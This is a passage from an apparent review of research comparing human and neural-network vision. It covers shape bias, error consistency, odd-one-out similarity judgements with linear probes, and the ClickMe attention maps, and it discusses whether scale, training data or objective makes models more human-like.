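Geirhos and colleagues therefore removed texture as a cue by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which left most outlines recognisable. The same BagNet scored only 10% on the repainted pictures, while ResNet-50 scored 79%. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50's shape bias was 81%, up from 22%.

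The experimenters had changed the prior while keeping the scale and the objective the same. By deciding that surfaces shouldn't help, they put a piece of knowledge about human vision into the training pictures. A network trained only on repainted pictures was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, getting 60.2% right compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both sets and then on the originals alone brought accuracy to 76.7%, and that network was also a better basis for locating objects in a scene.

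### Counting shared mistakes

Shape bias describes behaviour on rather peculiar images. A more general way to compare two observers is to ask whether they fail on the same pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted a statistic for this from the social sciences, Cohen's kappa, and called the result *error consistency*. The difficulty it addresses is that two accurate observers agree most of the time whatever they are doing. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their mistakes are independent, the probability that both are right or both are wrong is $c_{\text{exp}}$. Kappa expresses the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ relative to it:

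$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} .$$

Suppose a network gets 80 of 100 pictures right and a person gets 90. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, or 74 pictures. If they agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), about 0.23. They would then both get five pictures wrong, compared with two by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the two succeed and fail on the same pictures. Kappa cannot reach 1 when their accuracies differ. Even if the network missed all ten pictures that the person missed, kappa would only be 0.62.

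On the cue-conflict images, people agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.331. ResNet-50 agreed with people at 0.068, barely more than chance. AlexNet, a 2012 network that is much less accurate on ImageNet, scored slightly higher at 0.080. Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen standard networks and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy didn't tend to make more human-like errors on cue-conflict images or line drawings. They did on silhouettes, but on ordinary photographs their errors tended to be less human-like.

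The networks agreed with one another far more than people did. CORnet-S, which has feedback connections and was modelled on the primate visual system, had a kappa of 0.711 with plain ResNet-50 and only 0.066 with people. CORnet-S also led the main benchmark for predicting the activity of neurons, so its low agreement with people cast doubt on the idea that copying the brain's wiring would produce human-like behaviour.

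Kappa records only whether each answer was right or wrong. A person who takes a blurred dog for a wolf and a network that takes it for a teapot count as agreeing, although the previous section's question was precisely whether a network would treat the two alike. (A later section covers how human-like confusions change with computation, and another covers heatmaps of the regions people use.)

### Seventeen ways to spoil a picture

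A year later, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. Some of the models had been trained on hundreds of times as many photographs as ImageNet contains. Five of the sets were sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and repainted photographs. The other twelve used distortions such as noise, blur, low contrast and rotation, most at several strengths.

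The gap in accuracy had closed. The best models matched or beat people on most of the 17 sets, and the most accurate of all, a convolutional network called Noisy Student, beat them by a wide margin overall. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, so they might have done better with more time. Still, simply adding training data had done more for accuracy than any clever design. Similarity of mistakes was another matter, as a selection from the results shows:

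| Model | Training images | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50 (BiT-M) | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

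The ViT-L rows show vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. CLIP is OpenAI's model for matching pictures with text, and the version in the table also uses a transformer.

The most informative rows to compare are those that share a design. Training ResNet-50 on about 700 times as many pictures raised its accuracy from 55.9% to 67.7% but left its error consistency unchanged. Training ViT-L on ten times as many made it a little more accurate and its mistakes slightly less human-like. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, had one of the lower error consistency scores.

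These averages combine two opposite patterns. People were still more robust than the models on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images. On these sets, accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly, and training on more data improved both. Some models trained on large datasets, including CLIP, made mistakes on the sketches that were more like people's than like those of standard networks. On the other twelve sets, the best models outperformed people, and greater accuracy did not make errors more human-like. Perhaps a network must share some human strategies to recognise a sketch, but can use different ones to recognise a noisy image. This explanation fits the data, but the experiment didn't test it.

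In a regression across all 52 models, large training sets were associated with higher error consistency. The objective had no significant overall effect, although the benefit of more data depended on it. Networks trained with SimCLR, a method that uses no labels, were unusually resistant to noise. But networks trained on labels with the same cropping and colour changes were just as resistant, so the objective does not explain the resistance.

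CLIP's lead in error consistency is harder to explain. Noisy Student was trained on a comparable number of pictures and scored far lower, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole reason, though Noisy Student was trained on machine-made labels and CLIP on text from the web. Better labels alone don't seem to explain the lead either, because when Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, they found no clear gain on any measure. A CLIP model built on ResNet-50, which kept the caption-based objective, did poorly on most altered images, so the lead appears to come from the objective and the network design together.

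The content of the training pictures also strongly influenced which mistakes models made. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which differ in design but were both trained on ImageNet, had a kappa of 0.68 with each other. Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on the repainted version, had a kappa of 0.10. A collection of 940 million pictures from elsewhere differs from ImageNet in content as well as size, and comparisons between large and small training sets rarely separate the effects of the two.

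### Twenty-two billion parameters

None of the models in the 2021 comparison matched people's shape bias. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), by Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google, reported the closest result achieved through scale, a shape bias of about 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. That covers nearly nine tenths of the gap between ResNet-50's 22% and the human 96%, and the training images were not repainted to achieve it.

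We can't tell from this score which aspect of scale produced it. The model had far more parameters and training images than its predecessors, and it could also process more detailed images. A convincing answer would require versions of the same model that differ in only one of these respects. Enormous scale may be one way to reach a high shape bias, but it isn't the only one, since training on the repainted ImageNet took ResNet-50 to 81% with about a thousandth of the parameters and no additional photographs.

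### Doubts about the test

By this time shape bias had become a standard score for new vision models, and several groups began to ask what it measured. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test pushes networks towards texture and people towards shape. They object that the texture cues also contain shape, since a surface made of many small chairs still contains the outlines of chairs. The texture also covers both the object and the background, which favours texture in a network that gathers evidence from the whole picture. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape whenever they were unsure.

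Burgert and colleagues also object that preferring one cue when two conflict doesn't show dependence on it, because an observer may manage perfectly well with the other cue alone. So they removed or reduced one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them, with a 3-by-3 grid for the overall layout and a 6-by-6 grid for smaller parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people took the test, choosing their answers from a list of words instead of icons. The table gives each observer's accuracy as a percentage of their accuracy on the intact pictures.

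| Observer | Layout disturbed | Parts disturbed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 94 | 73 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Shuffling squares about 37 pixels wide within an image reduced ResNet-50 to 28% of its normal accuracy, while smoothing away the texture reduced its accuracy by only a fifth. A network that relied on texture should be little affected by this shuffling, since each square keeps its texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the apparent texture bias was actually a dependence on small pieces of shape.

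This is a good argument against the claim that convolutional networks rely only on surface texture, but they still differ from people. ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, while people lost 2%, so the network still depended on texture more. Shuffling the squares also creates new edges where they meet, which may lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape, and some modern training methods expose networks to similar disruptions. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also chose most of their pictures from those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so the selection wasn't neutral.

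The two ResNet-50 rows matter most for the question of scale because both networks have 25.6 million parameters, and a better training recipe alone raised the score for disturbed parts from 28% to 62%. DeiT and CLIP are also equal in size, at 86.6 million parameters. But no model in this study had more than 88 million, so the results don't show how models with billions of parameters would perform.

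Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, question the images themselves. They asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in such pictures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, participants reached 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures. This affects how to interpret the 96% figure, because a person who can't tell what the texture is supposed to be will answer with the shape, and that answer is weak evidence of a preference for shape.

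They make two further criticisms of the scoring. Shape bias is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same 80% as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score can therefore rise because a network recognises fewer textures, even if it recognises no more shapes. The test also ignores every answer outside a short list of categories. When all 1,000 classes were counted, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks put the correct shape first in 4% of the images and the correct texture first in 21%. With the short list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape bias is 16% with all the classes and 40% with the short list.

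Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from 6,000 images in 20 classes, half of them recognisable mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and half mainly by texture, such as strawberries. They score each cue separately, by how high the network ranks the correct answer among all classes. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 relied on texture and shape about equally on this test, with a texture share of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old one.

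Kim and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned pictures. On the old test, two of its three sizes, including the largest, showed no significant preference for shape, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that data alone produces a high shape bias. On the new test, all three preferred shape. Which result to believe depends on how far one trusts the new test. Its validation is somewhat circular, because Kim and colleagues cite as evidence for it that training methods they expected to increase shape bias did so. The balance between the two scores may also depend on which classes they picked.

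### The same pieces, rearranged

An object's overall shape is different from the small pieces of shape within it. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of pictures made by an image generator. In one pair, the same sixteen square pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another, so only the arrangement distinguishes the pictures. A model scores a point when it names both animals correctly. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about once in 81 attempts.

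BagNets can't use the arrangement of an image's parts, so they should do badly on the anagrams if the test works, and they scored between 1% and 6%. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The best of the 86 models, which came close to human scores, were transformers trained either to match images with text or to learn from images without labels. The clearest comparison is between two vision transformers of the same type, with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy (76.4% and 75.0%). The one trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, which learned by matching images with text, scored 77.8%. The difference came from something other than the number of parameters, possibly the objective or the training data, but this comparison can't separate the two.

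Training on repainted pictures greatly increased shape bias but barely changed the anagram score. Making networks resistant to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture designed to fool a classifier, also increased shape bias but did not improve the anagram score. So a network can reach a near-human shape bias and still be poor at seeing how the parts of an object fit together.

Doshi and colleagues also used the anagrams to test whether a network represents a wolf as more similar to an elephant made of the same pieces or to a second wolf made of different ones. In ResNet-50, the wolf was closer to the elephant right up to the last layer. EVA-CLIP, a large image-and-text model that scored 77.8% on the anagrams, started out the same way, but category mattered more from the middle layers onwards, and by the end the two wolves were closer together. In DINOv2, a high-scoring transformer,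 preventing distant patches from exchanging information in the middle layers largely destroyed the ability to solve the anagrams.

### Learning to see in the order that infants do

Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast and weak colour, and their vision takes years to mature, whereas networks get sharp, colourful photographs from the first round of training. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether this difference matters. They collected measurements of acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to the age of 25 and degraded the training pictures to match each age. In their main version, each pass through the data stood for two months of life. All tests used undegraded pictures.

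They trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34. The strongest version of the developmental diet gave 0.90, which is within the human range and above the 22-billion-parameter transformer's 0.87, but its higher shape bias came with lower accuracy. A milder version reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, at 65.0% compared with 63.0%. Lu and colleagues searched over many settings and chose these versions partly for their shape bias, which inflates the scores somewhat. But the search used a smaller set of pictures, and the results held up on the full set.

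Earlier work had concentrated on blur, but blur contributed little. In a moderate version with a shape bias of 0.85, the development of contrast sensitivity alone gave 0.73, while acuity alone gave 0.41. The order of the degradations also mattered, since the network gave fewer shape-based answers when Lu and colleagues shuffled them in time. These results are the strongest evidence in this section against the need for scale, because the score rose almost to the human level with no change in the number of parameters or photographs. The improvement came from knowledge about infants' vision, which did not include which objects people find alike and was never written into the objective.

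Because shape bias has the weaknesses described above, a second test in the same study is useful. It uses 6,874 scenes whose elements together form one of 16 abstract shapes, which people recognise easily. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of the scenes, and one trained on repainted pictures did so in 14.3%. Large multimodal models, which accept pictures and text, did little better even when the question told them to look for a shape. Llama 4 Scout scored 12.5%, GPT-4o 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and have since had several successors, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The ResNet-50 with the strongest developmental diet had the best result in the comparison, at 36.2%.

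## The odd-one-out test: which models group objects as people do

The tests in the previous section measure whether a network can name what it is shown. A network could name every silhouette correctly and still represent a dog as no more similar to a wolf than to a teapot. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether almost eighty trained networks judge similarity as people do, and their results are the best-known evidence that scale alone does not produce this ability.

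The networks were scored on the THINGS triplets, where guessing gives 33.3% and the noise ceiling is 67.22%. The first set of scores depends only on the networks' original training.

### What changed the score

Ready-made networks usually differ in several ways at once, so Muttenthaler and colleagues picked out groups in which only one thing varied. All the networks in this table were trained on ImageNet. The first four share a design, and the last four share an objective, plain cross-entropy.

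| Network | Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Label smoothing | 77.6% | 45.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Penalty on large logits | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Plain cross-entropy | 76.9% | 50.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 52.8% |
| Inception-V1 | Plain cross-entropy | 73.6% | 50.4% |
| MobileNet-V2 (wide) | Plain cross-entropy | 74.7% | 50.7% |
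| ResNet-101 | Plain cross-entropy | 78.6% | 50.9% |
| NASNet-L | Plain cross-entropy | 80.8% | 51.7% |

Odd-one-out accuracy changed by seven points when the objective changed, but by little more than one when the design changed. The effect on ImageNet accuracy was the reverse, at one point for the objective and seven for the design.

Label smoothing is a common remedy for overconfident classifiers. It lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to about 90% and shares the rest equally among the other classes. For a picture of a dog, it therefore rewards a network for giving "wolf" the same probability as "teapot". By human standards this is false information about similarity, which may be why label smoothing lowered the score by five points. Cosine softmax computes the logits from the angles between the arrows and ignores their lengths. It raised the score by two points, which is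 harder to reconcile with the work on neural collapse, because fixing the lengths helped bring Koromilas and colleagues' networks close to equal angles between all classes.

None of these objectives contains information about what people find alike, so the comparison shows that the choice of objective matters, but not that the objective has to include human judgements.

The objective also mattered among four ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet's pictures without the labels. SimCLR and MoCo-v2, which learn to give two altered copies of a picture similar representations and different pictures dissimilar ones, scored 47.3% and 47.9%. Barlow Twins and SwAV, which don't separate individual pictures in this way, scored 42.4% and 42.3%, although their representations work better for classifying ImageNet.

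Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.099. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of ImageNet correctly and scored 50.5% on the triplets, while CLIP's large transformer classifies 83.9% correctly and scored 46.7%. To check that the triplet format wasn't responsible, Muttenthaler and colleagues built 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, whose classes are sorted into 20 broad groups. Each triplet had two pictures from one group and one from another. On these triplets, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.70. So better classifiers are better at finding the odd one out when fixed categories determine the answer, but that ability didn't carry over to matching people's choices.

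Among the ImageNet models, the number of parameters showed no relation to the score. ResNet-101 did no better than the smaller ResNet-50, and in one family of vision transformers the score fell from 40.3% for a small model to 37.0% for a large one. On two other sets of human judgements, the objective and the training data again made a difference, while the design and the number of parameters did not. In one set, 20 people had arranged 118 pictures on a screen, and in the other, 20 people had arranged 144.

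### The linear probe

Surprisingly, CLIP, which matches pictures with text, groups objects less like people do than AlexNet does. Perhaps its representation contains the right information but weights it wrongly. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for how animal-like the object is and one for how much the background looks like a kitchen. A dog in a kitchen is (1, 2), a wolf outdoors is (1, 0) and a teapot in a kitchen is (0, 2). The dog and the teapot are the closest pair, so the wolf is the odd one out. If we double the first number and halve the second, the three become (2, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 1). Now the dog and the wolf are the closest pair, so the teapot is the odd one out.

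A *linear probe* finds such a reweighting automatically. It multiplies every representation $\mathbf{x}_i$ by one matrix $W$, which can stretch, shrink and mix the numbers, and measures similarity on the result:

$$S_{ij} = (W\mathbf{x}_i)\cdot(W\mathbf{x}_j), \qquad p_{ab} = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}} .$$

Here $i$, $j$ and $k$ are the three pictures, and $p_{ab}$ is the predicted probability that a person will keep pictures $a$ and $b$ together and reject the third. In the example, the similarity of dog and wolf rises from 1 to 4 and that of dog and teapot falls from 4 to 1, so the probability of rejecting the teapot rises from 5% to 94%. The probe is fitted by minimising

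$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\log p_{a_s b_s} + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2 ,$$

where $a_s$ and $b_s$ are the pictures that the person kept together in triplet $s$. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy with the three possible pairs as its classes. The second discourages large entries in $W$, and a larger $\lambda$ makes it stricter. This objective does contain human judgement, but only $W$ learns from it, while the network itself stays as it was.

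The penalty is necessary because $W$ is large. ResNet-50's representation has 2,048 numbers, so $W$ has more than four million entries. To check that the probe generalised, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted it on two thirds of the objects and tested it on the remaining third. They had to discard every triplet that mixed the two groups, leaving about 433,000 triplets for fitting and 54,000 for testing.

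| Model | Training data | Before probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 38.3% | 50.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 44.6% | 56.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million captioned images | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | JFT, 3 billion labelled images | 53.9% | 61.2% |

CLIP gained 14 points and overtook every ImageNet model. Much of its low first score therefore came from the weighting. The matrices also improved agreement with the two sets of screen arrangements, although neither set had been used to fit them. This is good evidence that the matrices captured something about how people judge similarity, and not just the habits of people doing the triplet task.

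### Would more data close the gap?

After probing, all the image-and-text models and the JFT transformer scored between about 60% and 61.5%. VICE, a statistical model fitted directly to the human answers, scored about 64%. The image-and-text models scored about the same even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that more data would be unlikely to close the gap. They suggested adding other kinds of supervision while the model learns its representation, and a later project, AligNet, did this with human similarity judgements.

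The evidence for their inference is fairly strong if "more data" means more images of the same sort. The best model trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images reached 56.7% after probing, and the best CLIP model, trained on 400 million, reached 61.1%. At the same gain per doubling of data, a model trained on 6.6 billion images should have scored about two points higher, but BASIC-L, which was trained on that many, scored 61.2%. These models also differ in design, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement has clearly slowed.

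The advantage over ImageNet models doesn't require captions. The JFT transformer was trained only on labels and did as well as BASIC-L. Although these labels aren't sentences, they are still a form of language, because they sort the images into about 30,000 named classes.

The effect of variety is harder to assess, because variety usually grows with the number of images in these comparisons. Moving from ImageNet to ImageNet-21K, which has more images and many more classes, raised ViT-B/16's score after probing by six points and a smaller transformer's by eight, but it didn't improve ViT-L/16 (51.4% with ImageNet and 51.3% with ImageNet-21K). Ecoset is about as large as ImageNet and uses everyday categories to make networks more like human vision. An AlexNet trained on it scored 51.3%, compared with 53.8% for one trained on ImageNet. So the content of a collection matters, but choosing categories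 because they matter to people doesn't reliably improve a model's agreement with them.

The same results also qualify the claim about model size. After probing, the scores of five CLIP ResNets trained on the same data rose steadily with model size, from 59.9% to 61.1%. That gain is only a little over one point, but it is about seven times the gap between the largest CLIP ResNet and BASIC-L. CLIP's three transformers showed no such trend.

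The 64% target also somewhat favours VICE, which is trained on judgements about the same objects it is tested on, whereas the probes are tested on objects left out of their training. Part of the three-point gap probably comes from this difference and would remain even if a model's representation were perfectly human-like, given a limited number of judgements.

On triplets where VICE predicts that people will nearly all agree, CLIP, BASIC-L and the JFT transformer made almost no errors, even without a probe. ImageNet models got between 10% and 30% of these triplets wrong. The models trained on larger collections therefore got the obvious cases right, such as the cat, the dog and the candelabra, and their remaining errors were mostly on triplets where people themselves are less sure.

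### Animals, sport and royalty

VICE describes each object with 45 numbers, most of them close to zero. Many of the numbers correspond to a recognisable idea, such as food or vehicles, so it is possible to look at one idea at a time. Muttenthaler and colleagues kept only the triplets that VICE predicts correctly, which raises the maximum score to 100%, and sorted them by the idea that most strongly linked the two similar objects.

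Food and animals were easy to recover from the networks' representations, but objects related to sport or royalty were hard, especially from ImageNet models. A ball and a racket look quite different but are related by how people use them. This would explain why the models trained on larger and more varied collections did much better on sport, though the experiment didn't test this. The more important an idea was to people, the easier it generally was to recover.

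Models trained on more data did not do better in every category. Before probing, the best ImageNet model beat the JFT transformer on triplets about tools, technology, paper and liquids. On vehicles, ResNets trained with cosine softmax did best, and image-and-text models were among the worst. The probe removed most of these reversals, but models trained on more data still did worse on outdoor objects and powdery things.

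### Two dinosaurs and a contrary result

People use similarity to learn as well as to sort pictures. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks predict how people learn something new, and found that larger models predicted this better.

In the first task, 91 people delivered gifts to two dinosaurs with opposite tastes. In each of 120 trials, participants saw a new THINGS picture, chose a dinosaur and learned whether the choice was right. Each participant had one hidden rule to learn, based on how metallic, how food-related or how animal-related the object was. In the second task, 82 people chose between two pictures in each of 60 trials, and the reward depended on the same kinds of property. Because no picture appeared twice, participants could do well only by generalising.

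Demircan and colleagues gave a linear learner the same sequence of trials each participant saw, with each picture represented as a list of numbers. These numbers came from one of 86 representations, most of them from vision models and a few from language models. They measured how well the learner's predictions matched the participant's choices, including the mistakes. CLIP models took the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second. Many of them predicted people's choices better than the numbers the experimenters had used to build the rules.

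Across the vision models, agreement with people rose with the number of parameters (a rank correlation of 0.48) and with the number of training images (0.52). Both results favour scale, and the first appears to contradict the odd-one-out results. Demircan and colleagues suggest that their tasks require more thought, making differences between models clearer.

Other explanations are less favourable to the models. The linear learner can give extra weight to whichever numbers predict the reward, so it resembles a probe more than a raw comparison of angles. The tasks also require only one property at a time, and food and animals are among the properties that networks represent best. An odd-one-out choice may depend on many properties, so a model that represents every property people use could still choose differently if it weighs them differently.

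The groups of models also differ. The claim that size has no effect is based on ImageNet models, whereas the 86 representations include many CLIP models, which have seen far more images than most of the others. As Demircan and colleagues acknowledge, a correlation across such a mixture can't separate the effect of size from that of data or objective. The two tests still agree to some extent, since a model's fit to the learning tasks correlated with its odd-one-out accuracy at 0.54 before probing and 0.61 after.

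One comparison in the study holds the images constant, using models of several sizes trained on the same 15 million captioned images. At every size, models trained to match images with captions predicted people's responses better than those trained with SimCLR, which ignores the captions, and combining the two objectives worked best. This is better evidence that language helps than the odd-one-out results, although the training data are not quite equal because captions add information.

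Demircan and colleagues also tested three families of models that other researchers had adjusted using human data. None predicted human learning consistently better than the unadjusted originals. One method, gLocal, helped some models but not others, even though it had used the THINGS triplets, which were also the source of the tasks' hidden rules.

### When the wrong model fits best

A linear probe makes a network agree better with people, but it may also hide differences between networks. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) measured how often this leads to the wrong conclusion. To do this, they created artificial participants whose true representation they knew.

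The researchers fitted a probe for each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million judgements from an enlarged version of the THINGS data. They then had one fitted model answer new triplets, with enough randomness to match the disagreement among people. Next, they refitted all 20 models from scratch to these artificial answers. If the usual method works, the model that produced the answers should predict them best.

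With a few thousand triplets, the network that had produced the answers came out as their best match less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for a random guess among 20 models. With 100,000 triplets it did so in fewer than half the simulations, and even 4.2 million didn't bring the figure to 80%. Limiting every model to 500 numbers per picture, so that all the matrices were the same size, made no difference. The mistakes were also systematic. A CLIP model built on ResNet-50 often came out as the best match for another network's answers. The networks that most often failed to come out as the best match for their own answers tended to be those whose representations the probe had changed most.

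Avitan and Golan then added ten more models and asked an easier question, whether the winning model at least had the right kind of training (with labels, without labels or with text). It did in 73.7% of cases. This matters because researchers often use probe scores to argue for one kind of training over another.

The five-point advantage of the large-data models over ImageNet models is therefore weaker evidence about their original representations than it looks, and differences of half a point among the leaders mean very little. This objection doesn't apply to the controlled comparisons made before probing, because nothing in them was fitted to human answers. Using only unprobed scores makes models easier to tell apart, but without probing the models predict human answers much less well, and CLIP's poor first score shows how misleading the raw angles can be.

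The study also weakens the argument that data has stopped helping. With the full matrix and the enlarged set of judgements, several models came close to the limit set by human disagreement, and no single model was significantly better than the rest. Avitan and Golan used about three times as many judgements as Muttenthaler and colleagues and a different penalty on the matrix. Some of the gap in the earlier study may have come from fitting the probe to too few human answers rather than from a flaw in the networks. Both studies still needed human judgements to achieve their results.

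The simulations cover only one task, and the true model was always among the candidates. In a real experiment it isn't, because none of the networks is a human brain. The risk of picking a misleading winner may well be higher there.

### Newer models

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested models from 2022 or earlier. More recent comparisons use different tests, so we can't simply add their results to the old table.

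*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared two vision transformers trained on labels with four newer models, CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. The last two learn from images without labels. The models generally agreed with people less on broad similarities, such as those in THINGS, than on fine visual detail. The study also tested how easily people could understand what the models had learned. Participants saw examples of a visual feature that a model responds to and had to click where it would appear in a new picture. The larger label-trained transformer scored 86, where 50 is chance, while the four newer models scored between 71 and 80. Across the six models, this score correlated with agreement on THINGS at 0.84. The sample is only six models, all small by current standards, but the results give no sign that newer training methods automatically improve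 agreement with people on broad similarities.

Large multimodal models can answer an odd-one-out question in words. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows a model three numbered objects from THINGS and asks which is least similar to the other two. It compares the answer with the most common human choice and puts the ceiling at 86.3%. This is far above the older test's ceiling of 67.22% because the most common choice is much more predictable than any one person's answer. A score of 65% would therefore be almost perfect on the older test but mediocre on this one. A model's answer in words may also differ from the one implied by the angles between its representations.

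*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) reports scores on its own odd-one-out test. In the InternVL3.5 family, the score rose from 38.9% with one billion parameters to 53.9% with four billion, and then only to 56.0% with 14 billion. Size clearly helped here, at least up to four billion parameters. GPT-5.4 scored 57.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.0%; both have since had successors. The best score, 65.0%, came from a model with only eight billion parameters that was trained specifically to judge similarity, though it had the advantage of being tested on the kind of triplets it was trained for.

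Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, used a different comparison, asking 115 people which of two pairs was more alike. They found only partial agreement between people and 12 widely used models, five of which handle images. Four of those five are versions of CLIP, so the result provides little evidence about the newest systems.

Both scale and the choice of training classes have raised agreement on THINGS since 2022. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), the networks trained on only a few very broad classes agreed best with human judgements.

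## Where people and models look: the ClickMe experiments

A network can pick the same odd one out as a person for the wrong reason. If the dog and the wolf are photographed in snow and the teapot in a kitchen, the network can pick the teapot from the backgrounds alone. Thomas Serre's group at Brown University has therefore compared which parts of a picture people and networks rely on. Its results go further than those in the previous sections and support the claim that more accurate models are now becoming less human-like.

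### A guessing game with a network

The human data come from ClickMe, an online game that Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) describe in *Learning what and where to attend*. A player sees an ImageNet picture with its category written above it, and paints over the parts that matter most for recognising the object. The game reveals only these parts to the player's partner, a neural network. The round ends when the correct category is among the network's top five guesses, or after seven seconds. Players score more points the sooner the network succeeds.

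1,235 people produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 pictures, or about 2.4 maps per picture. They mostly marked the faces of animals, even snakes, and the wheels, engines and cockpits of vehicles.

ClickMe players may have learned what helps the network rather than what helps people. An earlier version of the game, Clicktionary, paired two people, and its maps correlate strongly with ClickMe's. Linsley and colleagues also flashed partly hidden pictures at 120 people, who had about half a second to decide whether each showed an animal. Participants who saw the parts marked in ClickMe reached their best performance with 6% of the pixels visible. A second group, who saw the parts that attract attention when people look at a picture without a task, needed the whole picture to reach theirs. The marked parts are therefore enough for recognition, though people who see the whole picture may also use other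 parts, such as a dog's legs.

### From a network's answer to a map

A network can't play the game, so *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) computes the network's map from gradients. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the network's output changes when that pixel changes slightly. If raising a pixel on the dog's snout by 0.01 raises the "dog" score by 0.05, the gradient there is 5. If the same change to a grass pixel raises the score by 0.001, the gradient is 0.1, so the snout stands out on the map.

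For each picture, they computed the rank correlation between the model's map and the average human map. They divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players. A score of 38% therefore means a raw correlation of about 0.25.

Gradients and clicks don't measure quite the same thing. Suppose a network recognises a dog by its snout or its ears, each of which adds 1 to a score that can't exceed 1. When both are visible, a small change to either leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero, even though hiding both parts would reduce the score to 0. A ClickMe player starts from a hidden picture, where uncovering either part helps. Real networks are rarely this extreme, but a low gradient doesn't prove that a network ignores a region.

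### More accurate, less alike

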